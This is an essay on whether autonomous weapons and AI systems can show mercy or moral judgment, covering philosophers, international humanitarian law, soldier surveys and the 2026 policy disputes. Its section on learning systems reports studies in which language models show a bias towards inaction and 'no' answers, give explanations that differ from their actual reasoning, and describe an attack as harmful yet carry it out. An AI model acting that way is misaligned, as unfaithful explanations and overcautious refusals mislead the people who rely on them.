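An engineer could prohibit the robot from attacking defenceless soldiers, defined as those who have no weapon within reach and are taking no part in the fighting. The robot would then spare the bather, but it would be obeying a stricter law rather than showing mercy, because it would no longer have permission to shoot him. Any mercy would come from the person who wrote the rule. Under the same order, even a soldier who would have enjoyed shooting the bather would have to hold fire.

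The new rule also fits the original cases badly. It would protect a bomber crew asleep before a raid, whom few armies would agree to spare, but not Lussu's officer if he wore a pistol. The engineer could add exceptions for both, but the next case would probably need another.

The example of the bather is a problem for the claim that a robot exhibits compassion by obeying the laws of war. Graves and his sergeant both obeyed those laws, but only Graves was reluctant to shoot. If two people can comply equally and differ in compassion, compassion is not the same as compliance.

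Arkin's group can reasonably answer that they claimed the robot would have compassion for civilians, the wounded and other noncombatants, and that the bather was none of these. They could add that mercy towards lawful targets is rare and unreliable. The bather's life depended on who was holding the rifle, and he died. Most civilians would gain far more from fighters who never broke the law than from fighters who occasionally spared an enemy. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* similarly requires only that a robot perform better than the average human soldier.

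This is a good argument for using such robots, if they really would obey the law. But it is an argument that they would be reliable, and Sharkey's refusal to call them compassionate did not deny that. Most people would call someone law-abiding, rather than compassionate, if that person's concern for others stopped exactly where their legal duties did.

### Writing judgment down

The engineer's trouble with exceptions illustrates a more general argument. In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. Danaher sets out their first one in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

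1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning that they can reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sometimes strike people as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. In his view, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, making people laugh is usually a reason to tell a joke, but not if they will be laughing at a colleague's stammer.

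The legal scholar Sara Kendall makes a related point about law in *Law's Ends* (2019), where she writes that "there is no rule for the application of rules". Under the new prohibition, somebody has to decide whether a man whose rifle is ten metres away is defenceless. Under a further rule, ten metres could count as far enough, but somebody would then have to decide about a man who is running towards his rifle.

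Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, replies that moral judgment resists codification only because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another, and that critics who object to robots on this ground are therefore asking more of machines than of people. Disagreement does explain some of the difficulty. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a rescue robot that must choose between a large group and a small one. Under one moral theory it should save the larger group, and under another it should give everyone an equal chance of rescue, so a programmer cannot satisfy both. But disagreement doesn't explain the case of the bather, because Graves could have been perfectly consistent all his life and still been unable to list in advance everything that would make him lower a rifle.

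In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) denies that a machine's decision to attack is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. As Arandjelović reports her argument, a weapon does not need sophisticated moral judgment if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. A robot that hunted submarines in an empty stretch of ocean might meet this standard. But the commander would then be supplying the judgment, and would have to supply any mercy too. A commander who sent the robot to a trench would have decided whether to spare the bather before anyone knew he was there.

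### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, did not think the main question was whether computers could make such decisions. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he distinguishes deciding, which a program can do by computation, from choosing, which requires judgment.

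Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, recalls Weizenbaum's dispute with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in court, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

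According to Weizenbaum, a machine lacks a human life, including a body, a childhood and the problems that people face because they are human. A judge who has brought up children knows something about what a prison sentence would do to a mother and her baby. One might object that judges often sentence people whose lives are nothing like their own, and learn what they need to know from reports and testimony that a computer could also process. Weizenbaum could reply that a judge understands the testimony by comparing it with her own experience. This may be true of human judges, but it does not show that nothing else could understand people.

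Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, revived the contrast in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", including the statistical pattern-finding of machine learning, so his argument does not depend on hand-written rules. Smith defines judgment as deliberation that fits the situation and is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He argues that a reckoning system lacks any commitment to the world its data represent.

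Suppose a pension office's records list a woman as dead, and she comes to the counter to ask where her money is. A clerk with judgment believes her and corrects the record, because the record is supposed to be true of her. A program could flag the contradiction if someone had told it to look for one, but on Smith's view it would not matter to the program whether the woman or the record was right. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn".

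Weizenbaum would object to the governor on the grounds that people should not hand over decisions about killing, even to a program that gets them right. Smith would object that the governor works with the label "combatant" and has no grasp of the man to whom the label applies. Graves also knew the bather was a combatant, but he hesitated because of something the label left out. Smith does not rule out that a machine could someday have judgment, and he thinks reckoning is very useful for tasks that don't need judgment.

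### Law that cannot become code

Kalpouzos applies this criticism to the laws of war. The "double elevation" of his title is an attempt to use technology to rise above one's enemy, by attacking from a distance, and above oneself, by escaping human anger, panic and error. He quotes Arkin as an example of the second ambition. He thinks lawyers support that ambition when they ask only whether a future machine could comply with a rule, because they have already accepted that the rule could be written as code.

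Kalpouzos illustrates the futility of perfect codification with Jorge Luis Borges's story about an empire whose mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire, matching it at every point, which later generations find useless. He also cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argues that disputes about proportionality concern substance and not only vague wording. If two officers disagree about whether destroying a bridge is worth ten civilian lives, a more precise definition of "excessive" would not settle the matter unless it incorporated one officer's view.

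MacIntosh (2017) defends almost the opposite position. He argues that law and morality are structured like automata, and that people should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as much as possible because designers can build automata without human biases. He sees little difference between sending a robot into battle and sending a soldier, since in both cases someone delegates to an agent they do not then directly control.

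MacIntosh's argument works best for rules such as the ban on shooting soldiers who have surrendered. This rule protects prisoners partly because it leaves captors little to decide. A frightened or vengeful soldier who used his own judgment about each prisoner might kill some of them. Kalpouzos therefore goes too far when he says the value of law lies "precisely in what cannot be grasped in computational form". His claim fits proportionality much better, which requires someone to weigh things that have no common measure.

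Kalpouzos is most convincing about responsibility. If a commander accepts a computed figure for how many civilian deaths a target is worth, perhaps nobody has judged whether the figure is right. This can happen even if a person approves every strike. Kalpouzos warns that people who rely on such systems could become the "killer robots" themselves, so he doubts that keeping a human in the loop is enough.

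### Right actions and right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also raise an objection that applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly. Just war theory traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention, and they extend this requirement to the people who do the fighting. They hold that anyone deciding matters of life and death should act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires something like a belief or a desire, which they think a machine cannot have. A machine that always attacked the right targets would therefore still not act for the right reasons.

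They support this with the example of a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he enlists and kills scores of its soldiers, always within the laws of war. His side has a just cause, but most people would still find something wrong with what he does and would rather the army sent someone else.

A machine has no hatred, so this comparison is not close enough by itself. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore add a sociopath, in a passage that *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes in full. The sociopath gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. He is good at following orders and also keeps to the rules. They conclude that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be equally uneasy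 about sending an autonomous weapon.

According to Arandjelović, Burri answers that the sociopath is an imperfect agent whom better people keep under control, whereas the imagined machine makes no moral mistakes. This seems right, because much of the unease about the sociopath, and about the official who despises his detainees, comes from wondering what they would do under different rules. But the reply doesn't help the case for the governor, which would enforce whatever rules a worse commander gave it.

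Another reply is that real soldiers do not meet the standard either. Arandjelović argues that professional soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons, because they let their governments decide whether they fight. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) concludes that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but might not. Considering reasons alone, human troops would be preferable only if they were ideal.

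Even Orwell's reasons were mixed. He admitted that he was a poor shot, that the man was running, and that he was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench. He said he held fire partly because of the trousers. If mercy required pure motives, one of its best-known examples would not count. It seems enough that the man's helplessness influenced Orwell's decision.

Danaher uses invented figures to show the harm that insisting on right reasons could do. In the example, a soldier with sound moral judgment attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and often misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral reasons does so only 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to explain to the families of the soldier's extra victims that he had at least acted for the right reasons.

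Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this, because they do not argue for an absolute ban. They describe the lack of right reasons as a strong objection, but one that other considerations, such as a large reduction in mistakes, could outweigh. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any argument against the weapons must outweigh the moral reasons for developing them.

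The objection also seems to apply to driverless cars. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an argument that would not condemn technology most people welcome, but a car whose brakes have failed may have to steer towards one pedestrian or another. Dombrovszki argues that the car, like the weapon, would then make a life-and-death decision without acting for moral reasons. He concludes that people who accept the cars and reject the weapons apply a double standard.

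A self-driving car has to choose whom to hit only when something has gone badly wrong, while an autonomous weapon chooses whom to attack whenever it works as intended. The objection is therefore stronger against weapons, but it still applies to cars. If the lives that self-driving cars save can outweigh it, supporters of autonomous weapons can reasonably ask that any lives those weapons save be weighed against it too.

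The argument from reasons is therefore better at explaining why a machine might not be humane than at showing that armies must not use it. A family who survive because a robot correctly applied a rule have no reason to complain. But when people call a soldier merciful, they are also describing his reasons for not shooting.

### Systems that learn from cases

Danaher thinks the codifiability argument leaves out machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in many examples instead of following principles a programmer wrote. A program can recognise faces without a list of rules describing each one. If judgment is more like recognising a face than applying a statute, the fact that nobody can write it down as rules is no reason to think a machine couldn't learn it.

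Kalpouzos disagrees, arguing that learning systems still operate within parameters that people have set and "mimic rather than think". He also wrote that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks. That is no longer a fair description of systems that write software and discuss moral dilemmas in detail. It is harder to settle whether they only mimic judgment, but recent studies of language models provide some evidence.

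Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that 501 Americans preferred moral explanations by a GPT model to those written by a representative sample of Americans. In another study in the paper, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

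This makes it hard to argue that a machine's moral advice will always look crude or mechanical. But these ratings, like the ratings of compassion, measure only how good a reply seems. Appiah was also writing for newspaper readers, who may want to be surprised or entertained as well as advised.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they preferred inaction more strongly than people did when breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. A second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers rephrased the question.

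A model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether to shoot the bather, and "no" again when asked whether to let him go. The first answer on its own would look like mercy. A general preference for inaction could also keep a robot from firing at the bather, but it might equally keep the robot from defending a village under attack. In both cases, the robot would spare a person without responding to anything about them.

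Cheung and colleagues found the same biases when they used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and traced them to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The models they tested are now old, and different training might remove the problem. Human judgment also varies with wording, though the people in the study did not show the models' bias towards "no".

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found another kind of inconsistency. It tested models on moral conflicts, giving them each side's account. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. This is lenient but not merciful, because mercy means recognising that someone has done wrong and sparing them anyway.

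*MoReBench*, by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), examines the reasoning behind a model's answers. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. The researchers found that neither a model's size nor its performance in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. This gives Weizenbaum and Smith some support, since skill at calculation did not bring skill at moral reasoning. The test also counts a little against the codifiability argument, because experts could write down about 23 considerations for each case, even if nobody could write a list that covered every case in advance.

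Learned models pose a different problem for the argument from reasons because a language model can produce many reasons, whereas the governor plainly has none of its own. Arandjelović argues that a reason is only a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and that connections in an artificial neural network could serve as one just as well as those in a brain. If he is right, a machine could act for a reason, but people would still need to find out which one, and the model's own explanation may be unreliable.

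In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who will be saved from a runaway trolley. They report that the models tended to appeal to moral duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but appealed more to good consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. People also invent reasons after the fact, but the finding means a model's explanation of why it spared someone would not be enough to show that it had been merciful.

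Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) address this difficulty in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model can perform well by reproducing something from its training data. Asking a model about Graves's bather would be a weak test, because its training data probably includes Walzer, or at least discussions of Walzer.

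A better test would use unfamiliar cases and change one detail at a time. The target might be bathing, asleep, carrying a child's toy, or walking back to his gun, and the evaluator would check whether the robot's decision depended on the details that mattered and no others. The test would also have to measure what the robot does, since Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harming a real person and then carry it out.

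Even a system that passed might have learned something other than mercy. Suppose an army trained a targeting system on thousands of past cases, with military lawyers labelling each attack as lawful or unlawful. The lawyers would have to label the attack on the bather lawful, and the system would learn to fire. If the army instead labelled the cases by what soldiers actually did, the result would depend on how many had acted like Lussu and how many like the sergeant. To teach mercy, the army would need examples in which soldiers were free to shoot and chose not to, and it would have to give the machine the same freedom. Few commanders would want a weapon that sometimes declined a lawful order to fire for reasons they could not predict.

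## Whether humane warfare needs compassionate fighters

Several critics of autonomous weapons argue that war cannot stay humane without fighters capable of compassion, and some think the laws of war already require such fighters.

### Humane treatment in the law

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an article, usually called Common Article 3, that covers civil wars and other conflicts not fought between states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the article's rules are also a minimum standard for wars between states. Each side must treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered and those who are sick, wounded or captive. The article bans murder, torture, hostage-taking, degrading treatment and executions without a proper trial, and it obliges both sides to collect and care for the wounded.

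"Humanely" describes the treatment here, so even the official who despises his detainees can comply with Common Article 3.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the standard commentary on the Conventions. The 1952 edition left "humanely" undefined, on the ground that no list of forbidden acts could keep up with the imagination of future torturers, and that a longer list would be more restrictive. The 2016 edition adds that humane treatment depends on the circumstances, including a person's age, health, background and past experiences. Two nights in a dark cell might be bearable for one prisoner but inhumane for another who was once buried under a collapsed house.

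On this reading, whoever holds the prisoner has to notice what matters about him in particular. This requires moral judgment, which would be hard to write into a governor that has a single condition for "surrendered or wounded", but it doesn't require feeling. A doctor with little sympathy for the prisoner could still read his file and move him to a cell with a window.

The Martens clause is vaguer. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed as a compromise that, in cases the treaty did not cover, international law based on custom, humanity and public conscience would still protect people. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the clause, using the phrases "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

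Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. Its most modest reading is as a reminder to states that customary law still binds them on matters a treaty does not cover, while the most ambitious is that a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or the public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find that it outlawed nuclear weapons in every circumstance. If the clause does not ban nuclear weapons outright, it seems unlikely to ban autonomous weapons without a further argument about what humanity requires.

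### The case for compassion

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, made part of that argument in April 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He asked states to suspend the development and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Heyns accepted much of Arkin's case. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Heyns agreed such weapons "would not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". But Heyns thought that life-and-death decisions may also call for compassion and intuition, which people might have and robots do not.

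Heyns later argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of killing, even if it is more accurate than a person. He also thought the most offensive part of being killed by a machine was losing any hope of mercy. A man who has dropped his rifle but not yet raised his hands, for example, might plead with a soldier. This argument concerns what the victim can still hope for, whereas Sparrow's argument about respect concerns how the attacker regards the victim.

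Human Rights Watch connected compassion to the Martens clause in its 2018 report *Heed the Call*. It argued that the principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. It said that compassion and ethical judgment lead people to treat one another this way, and that machines have neither. The report also described an innate human resistance to killing. It cited opinion polls and statements by scientists and religious leaders as evidence of the public conscience.

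The argument is weak where it infers what the law demands from what usually motivates humane treatment. Most parents feed their children out of love, but a law that requires parents to feed their children does not require love. Human Rights Watch could answer that the law can rely on a motive without requiring it. If states wrote the rules assuming that most fighters would feel some pity, those rules might be too permissive for fighters that feel none. That is a better argument, but it supports stricter rules for machines as much as it supports a ban.

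In April 2025, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic extended the argument to policing in *A Hazard to Human Rights*. Human rights law generally allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort. An officer facing a frightened man with a knife has to judge whether the man can be talked down, and may be the one who does it. The argument is stronger for policing than for war, because an officer who can safely spare the man must do so.

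### Heller's reply

Heller, who teaches at the University of Copenhagen, rejects both the legal and ethical forms of the argument from compassion. Some scholars hold that the laws of war explicitly require fighters to apply compassion. Heller answers that intentionally killing civilians is always illegal, so compassion could make a difference only to enemy fighters. He adds that no rule requires anyone to spare an enemy who has not surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds, so a soldier who does so is making an ethical decision rather than a legal one.

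He is right that the law does not require the feeling, but he passes over civilians whose deaths an attacker foresees and does not intend. The law permits some of these deaths, so a commander who calls off a lawful strike because three children have started playing nearby has shown civilians mercy that the law did not require. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law permits killing every enemy fighter. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that attackers should not kill someone when there is manifestly no need to, for example when they could capture him without risk. Some military lawyers rejected this. If the ICRC is correct, sparing an enemy fighter is sometimes a duty, though one that an unfeeling soldier could fulfil.

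Heller's second argument is that compassion prevents too little killing to make up for the harm that anger and fear do. Much of modern war gives fighters no chance to feel it, since a bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below. Drone crews are a less convincing example, because they sometimes watch a man and his family for days before an attack. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes, because a soldier who takes a farmer for an insurgent does not feel the pity he would feel for a farmer. Heller cites an estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and one by Larry Lewis of 50 per cent for Afghanistan.

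Heller weighs the lives that compassion saves against those of the civilians whom soldiers kill on purpose. He cites a project that lists 20 places where armed groups or governments deliberately kill more than 1,000 civilians a year. The My Lai massacre of 1968 shows both sides of his comparison. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between American troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out, but by then other Americans had killed several hundred people.

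A robot that could recognise civilians and had rules against shooting them would have killed none of the villagers, though it would not have landed to rescue anyone. But this comparison assumes that whoever sends the robot wants it to obey the law, and a government that orders its soldiers to massacre a village could give its robots different rules. Heller replies that engineers could build in the laws of war so that no commander can override them, and cites Arkin's two-key protection for the governor's permanent rules. That protection would stop a rogue lieutenant, but not a government that held both keys. Most of the killing on Heller's list is therefore poor evidence that machines would be an improvement.

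Heller's third argument is that compassion can do harm. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could shoot him, and decided to frighten him away. Walzer tells the story as an example of decency, like that of the naked soldier. Heller prefers the reaction of the sergeant, who said they should have killed the man because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression.

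The sergeant's point is good because he identified a danger to particular men. The speculation about the German's later crimes is weaker, since he might just as easily have deserted the next day. Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller is answering, defends only the freedom not to pull the trigger, and thinks mercy would be wrong towards a militia on its way to commit a massacre. Heller doubts that the freedom to hold fire is worth much. He cites figures from Vietnam in which about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy, and asks, as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher did, whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander might in principle have relented.

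Heller concludes that combat with machines will eventually be "more ethical and more humane" than combat with human soldiers. He calls the combat humane and denies that the machines decide anything, so Sharkey's complaint about humane robots does not apply to his claim. He also concedes that autonomous weapons might lead to more wars, because governments will find it easier to start a war if fewer soldiers and civilians die in it. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, but he thinks it applies to most modern weapons.

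### Killing without passion

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London and Neil Renic of the University of New South Wales replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They argue that critics don't need to believe soldiers are noble. In their view, flawed people wrote the laws of war for other flawed people, and assumed those people would understand what it means to end a life. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still has some idea that he may be killing someone.

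Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller compares today's soldiers with the machines he hopes for. They cite the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and describe what targeting software does now. With systems such as Project Maven, which the US military uses to find targets, a person may have to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Schwarz and Renic expect war fought this way to be less humane because its designers value speed and volume.

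This is a fair criticism of Heller's evidence, though he could use the same example to support his own view. He thinks human control of fast weapons is illusory, and would rather have people examine a weapon and its targets carefully before a mission, away from the noise and fear of combat. If 45 seconds is too short for judgment, armies can slow the machine down or have people make the judgment earlier. If they do neither, Schwarz and Renic have the stronger case.

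In "Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), Renic and Schwarz had already attacked the assumption that killing becomes more moral when it becomes less emotional. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was systematic. They argue that autonomous weapons erode restraint by encouraging people to regard their targets as less than fully human and by weakening the moral agency of those who do the killing.

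The Holocaust gives this argument some support. In 1941 SS leaders turned to gas partly because they worried about the strain of mass shootings on the men who carried them out. But the killers' distress was a weak obstacle. In Christopher Browning's study of a German police battalion, the commander offered to excuse men from its first massacre, and only about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at once.

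Heller could say that the orders made these killings criminal, and that a calm killer with good rules is better than an angry one. That seems right for a single soldier. But anger varies from person to person, so one soldier may kill a family in a rage while the man beside him tries to stop him. If an army gives a thousand drones the same software with a faulty description of a fighter, all of them will apply it and none will try to stop the others.

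### What surveys of soldiers found

Arkin's main evidence about human fighters is a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team. In 2006 the team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, mostly from units that had seen heavy combat. Some of the answers were alarming:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
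| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent reported damaging property, or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, when there was no need. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. Ethical violations were also more common among those who had been through more combat, and particularly among those who had lost a team member.

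The survey supports Arkin and Heller on the dangers of anger. The finding about lost comrades also gives Heller a better example than Anzio, since a soldier who kicks a prisoner over a friend's death that morning is cruel partly because he cared about his friend. But the survey doesn't prove that anger caused the mistreatment, because the angriest soldiers may also have had the most dangerous patrols. All the figures are self-reported, and some of the soldiers and Marines had reason to conceal what they had done.

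A more serious limitation for this dispute is that the survey counted wrongs but not acts of mercy. A corporal who thought about kicking a detainee but held back out of pity would have answered "no", and so would a corporal who had never met a detainee. Because the survey measured only the harm done by anger, it cannot show whether the good done by compassion outweighs it.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 on a US brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film clips to discuss battlefield ethics with their troops. After the training, the share of surveyed soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no control group, so something other than the training may have contributed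 to these changes. Even so, a robot's record should be compared with that of well-trained soldiers, not only with the worst figures from 2006.

Research on restraint suggests that fighters need more than a list of rules. In *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), the ICRC found that teaching the law influenced fighters' behaviour more when it was tied to their own values and their group's norms. A soldier who thinks "we don't do that" has a reason to hold back even when nobody will check. His motive may be pride in his regiment rather than compassion, but it is his own, and a rule can strengthen it.

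The evidence on resistance to killing is poor. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of US infantrymen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in battle. Later historians found little sign that he had collected the data. Heller's 90 per cent for Vietnam does not measure willingness to kill either, because soldiers also fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and some may aim to miss.

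### The evidence on machines

Armies have already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode. Heller lists cases in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, as well as the Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones. He adds that a person normally supervises the two drones, so it is unclear whether either has attacked autonomously. Without knowing that, nobody can tell which civilian deaths resulted from machine error, or which people a soldier would have spared.

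There is more evidence about software that recommends targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had relied on Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants, while knowing that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. According to the magazine's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military disputed this account. Lavender's 10 per cent is not comparable with McNeal's 70 per cent, because his figure is a share of civilian deaths and Lavender's is a share of the people it marked.

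No published trial seems to have compared autonomous weapons with soldiers in similar situations and counted both the unlawful killings and the people spared. Such a trial would also have to include the officers who decide where to send the robot, since a machine that shot no civilians in an empty desert would not have outperformed an infantryman in a crowded city. Heller's forecast may be correct, but at present it rests mostly on the failings of soldiers.

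### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy avoids the question of what a machine can feel by assigning judgment to people. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

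A commander could therefore satisfy the directive in the morning and that afternoon have a robot kill someone whom nobody had seen. Heller's proposal to examine weapons in advance fits the directive's wording well. In 2021 the ICRC objected that autonomous weapons remove "the possibility for restraint", meaning that a person may decide not to use force even when force is lawful. The directive does not guarantee this possibility, which depends on someone being able to change their mind shortly before force is used.

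The phrase may not last. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement. The directive seems to have survived, because in June President Trump ordered an update to it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has backed provisions to write human judgment into law, and said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill does not explain what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

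### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. An expert group finished its report in September 2026. 谭, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that on the last day American and Russian diplomats had several passages deleted, including requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. They also removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

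The treaty's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the wording had weakened to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

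The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

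Few of these disagreements depend on whether a machine can have compassion. A state could think that machines will never have it and still oppose a treaty, as Heller's argument would allow, or think that they might one day have it and still want a person to approve each attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the meaning of judgment became part of a commercial dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He added that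 without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

Here judgment is an ability that soldiers have and the weapon lacks. Anthropic seems to have also used the word in the directive's sense. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), the company reportedly sought terms against weapons without "context-appropriate human judgment and control", meaning judgment that people exercise over a weapon. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. He did not argue that machines could never acquire the ability to judge.

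The government argued mainly about who was entitled to decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it was also developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

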